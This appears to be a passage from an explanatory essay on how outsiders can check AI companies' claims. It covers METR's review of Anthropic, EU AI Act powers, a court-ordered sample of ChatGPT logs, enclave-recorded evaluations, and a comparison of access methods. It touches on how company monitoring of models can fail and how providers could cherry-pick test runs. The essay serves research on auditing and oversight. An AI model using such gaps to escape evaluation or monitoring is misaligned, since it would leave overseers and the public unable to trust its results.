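The effect on evaluators may be much the same in either case. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitoring system often fails, but isn't sure whether the details are sensitive. After seeing colleagues lose their jobs, the engineer may answer only the exact question asked. METR's report would then contain nothing false, but nobody outside the company would know what was missing. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on only about fifteen interviews, so a few cautious employees could affect its findings.

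Clear written rules would help, especially if they protected staff who answered an evaluator in good faith. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This policy is good for an evaluator, but Anthropic can change it.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The European Commission doesn't need a provider's agreement. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which give it several powers:

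- Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information needed to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if those documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts.
- Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.
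- Article 101 lets it fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the limit is 3% of turnover, because that is more than €15 million. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, but it can't end the Commission's powers by cancelling a contract. The public may still learn little from an evaluation, because Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and source code. They may have to withhold the same kinds of details that Anthropic redacted from METR's work.

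The Act also has a gap that voluntary access can fill. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may be outside the Commission's authority. Anthropic's Model 2 raises this problem, but the risk report that METR reviewed covers it.

### Twenty million chats by court order

Courts can also compel access. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against it in New York. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations were irrelevant and that disclosure would invade users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the conversations before handing them over, and a protective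 order restricted who could read them.

The publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles for ordinary users, and to rebut OpenAI's accusation that they had manipulated the chatbot to manufacture evidence. Receipts could have shown exactly how the publishers had prompted the model, but not how often other people received passages from the articles.

A random sample of conversations can reveal rare outputs if it is large enough. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a sample of 20 million would contain 20 examples on average, and the chance of finding none would be about e^-20, or two in a billion. If only one conversation in 20 million did, the sample would contain one example on average, and none about 37% of the time.

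The court's order gave this evidence to the lawyers and experts in one lawsuit. Someone outside the lawsuit with a disputed transcript can't demand the same search, and removing names and other details could make it harder to match a log to a particular person's chat. The sample also comes from OpenAI's own records, and a company could delete or alter records before handing them over, though it would risk severe court penalties if caught. In May 2025, Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

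### Recording an evaluation inside an enclave

An evaluator's report could provide some of the same evidence as a receipt if the evaluation ran in an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system and describes a prototype that ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The evaluator wouldn't need to see the provider's weights or show the provider its test questions.

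A version for a closed model could work like this:

1. The provider and the evaluator agree on a test program, and both check the measurement of the enclave that runs it.
2. The provider sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted test questions.
3. The program computes a hash of the weights, runs the questions, and records every prompt, answer and setting.
4. The enclave obtains an attestation document that contains hashes of the weights, the questions and the complete transcript.

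If the evaluator published the transcript, anyone could check that nobody had changed it since the test. The attestation would also link the results to one set of weights. If the provider then served the model from attested hardware and put the same hash in its receipts, customers could see that they were using the model the evaluator had tested.

The provider could still run the test twenty times and release the best transcript. To prevent this, the evaluator could keep its questions secret until an agreed start time and have the enclave number each run. A separate register would need to store the run numbers, because a restarted enclave might otherwise start counting from one again.

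Evaluations of agents would be harder to contain, because an agent may need websites, other programs and several machines, all of which can affect the result. A full record of outgoing requests would help expose an accidental internet connection, but someone would still have to read it. Anthropic, for example, had transcripts of its fourth security incident but overlooked them for months.

An enclave-recorded test also wouldn't have given METR any information about Anthropic's monitoring, because it would record how a model answered a set of questions. The withheld examples concerned how the company watches its models at work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An enclave can help make a test repeatable, but someone still has to choose which test to run.

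Hashes could also be useful for redacted reports. METR could publish a hash of its complete assessment combined with a secret random value, which would prevent anyone from using the hash to test guesses about the redacted text. If Anthropic agreed to release the redacted passages a few years later, when they were no longer commercially sensitive, readers could confirm that METR had written them at the time.

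### Comparing access with relays and notaries

| | Enclave relay | Notary | Voluntary access | Compelled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's consent | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| What outsiders can see | Requests and answers that pass through the relay | Requests and answers that the user reveals | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | Whatever the law or court order covers |
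| Who can check the evidence | Anyone who trusts the hardware and has the code audited | Anyone who trusts the notary | Mainly the evaluators | Officials, or the lawyers and experts in a case |
| How the provider can withdraw | Block the account or the relay's address | Block the account, or drop a version of TLS the notary needs | End the arrangement, or limit what staff may share | Challenge the order or decision in court |
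| How someone could deceive outsiders | The relay's owner forges hardware evidence, or the provider treats the account differently | The notary helps the user forge a session | The company withholds records, or the evaluator judges it too kindly | The company destroys or falsifies records |
| Cost | Often milliseconds per answer | About 1 to 16 seconds for a short answer | Weeks of expert work per assessment | Legal and technical work per case |

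A price per output makes sense only for relays and notaries. The enclave machine in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests cost $0.192 an hour. At 1,000 answers an hour, a similar machine would cost about 0.02 cents per answer. METR's November assessment took about 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks, but dividing that by a number of answers would be meaningless because METR assessed a company and didn't certify individual outputs.

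Readers have to trust an evaluator much as they would a notary, but an evaluator makes far more judgements. Two honest evaluators could disagree about how worrying the same examples of failed monitoring are. That kind of disagreement shouldn't arise between honest notaries reporting what a server sent.

Each kind of evidence can also test the other. Suppose an evaluator inside a company reports that a safety filter checks every customer's request. Customers could send harmless test phrases that should trigger the filter and save the receipts. If the phrases got through, the company couldn't dismiss the results as edited screenshots. The customers wouldn't know whether the filter had failed or someone had switched it off for their accounts, but the evaluator could find out from the company's logs.
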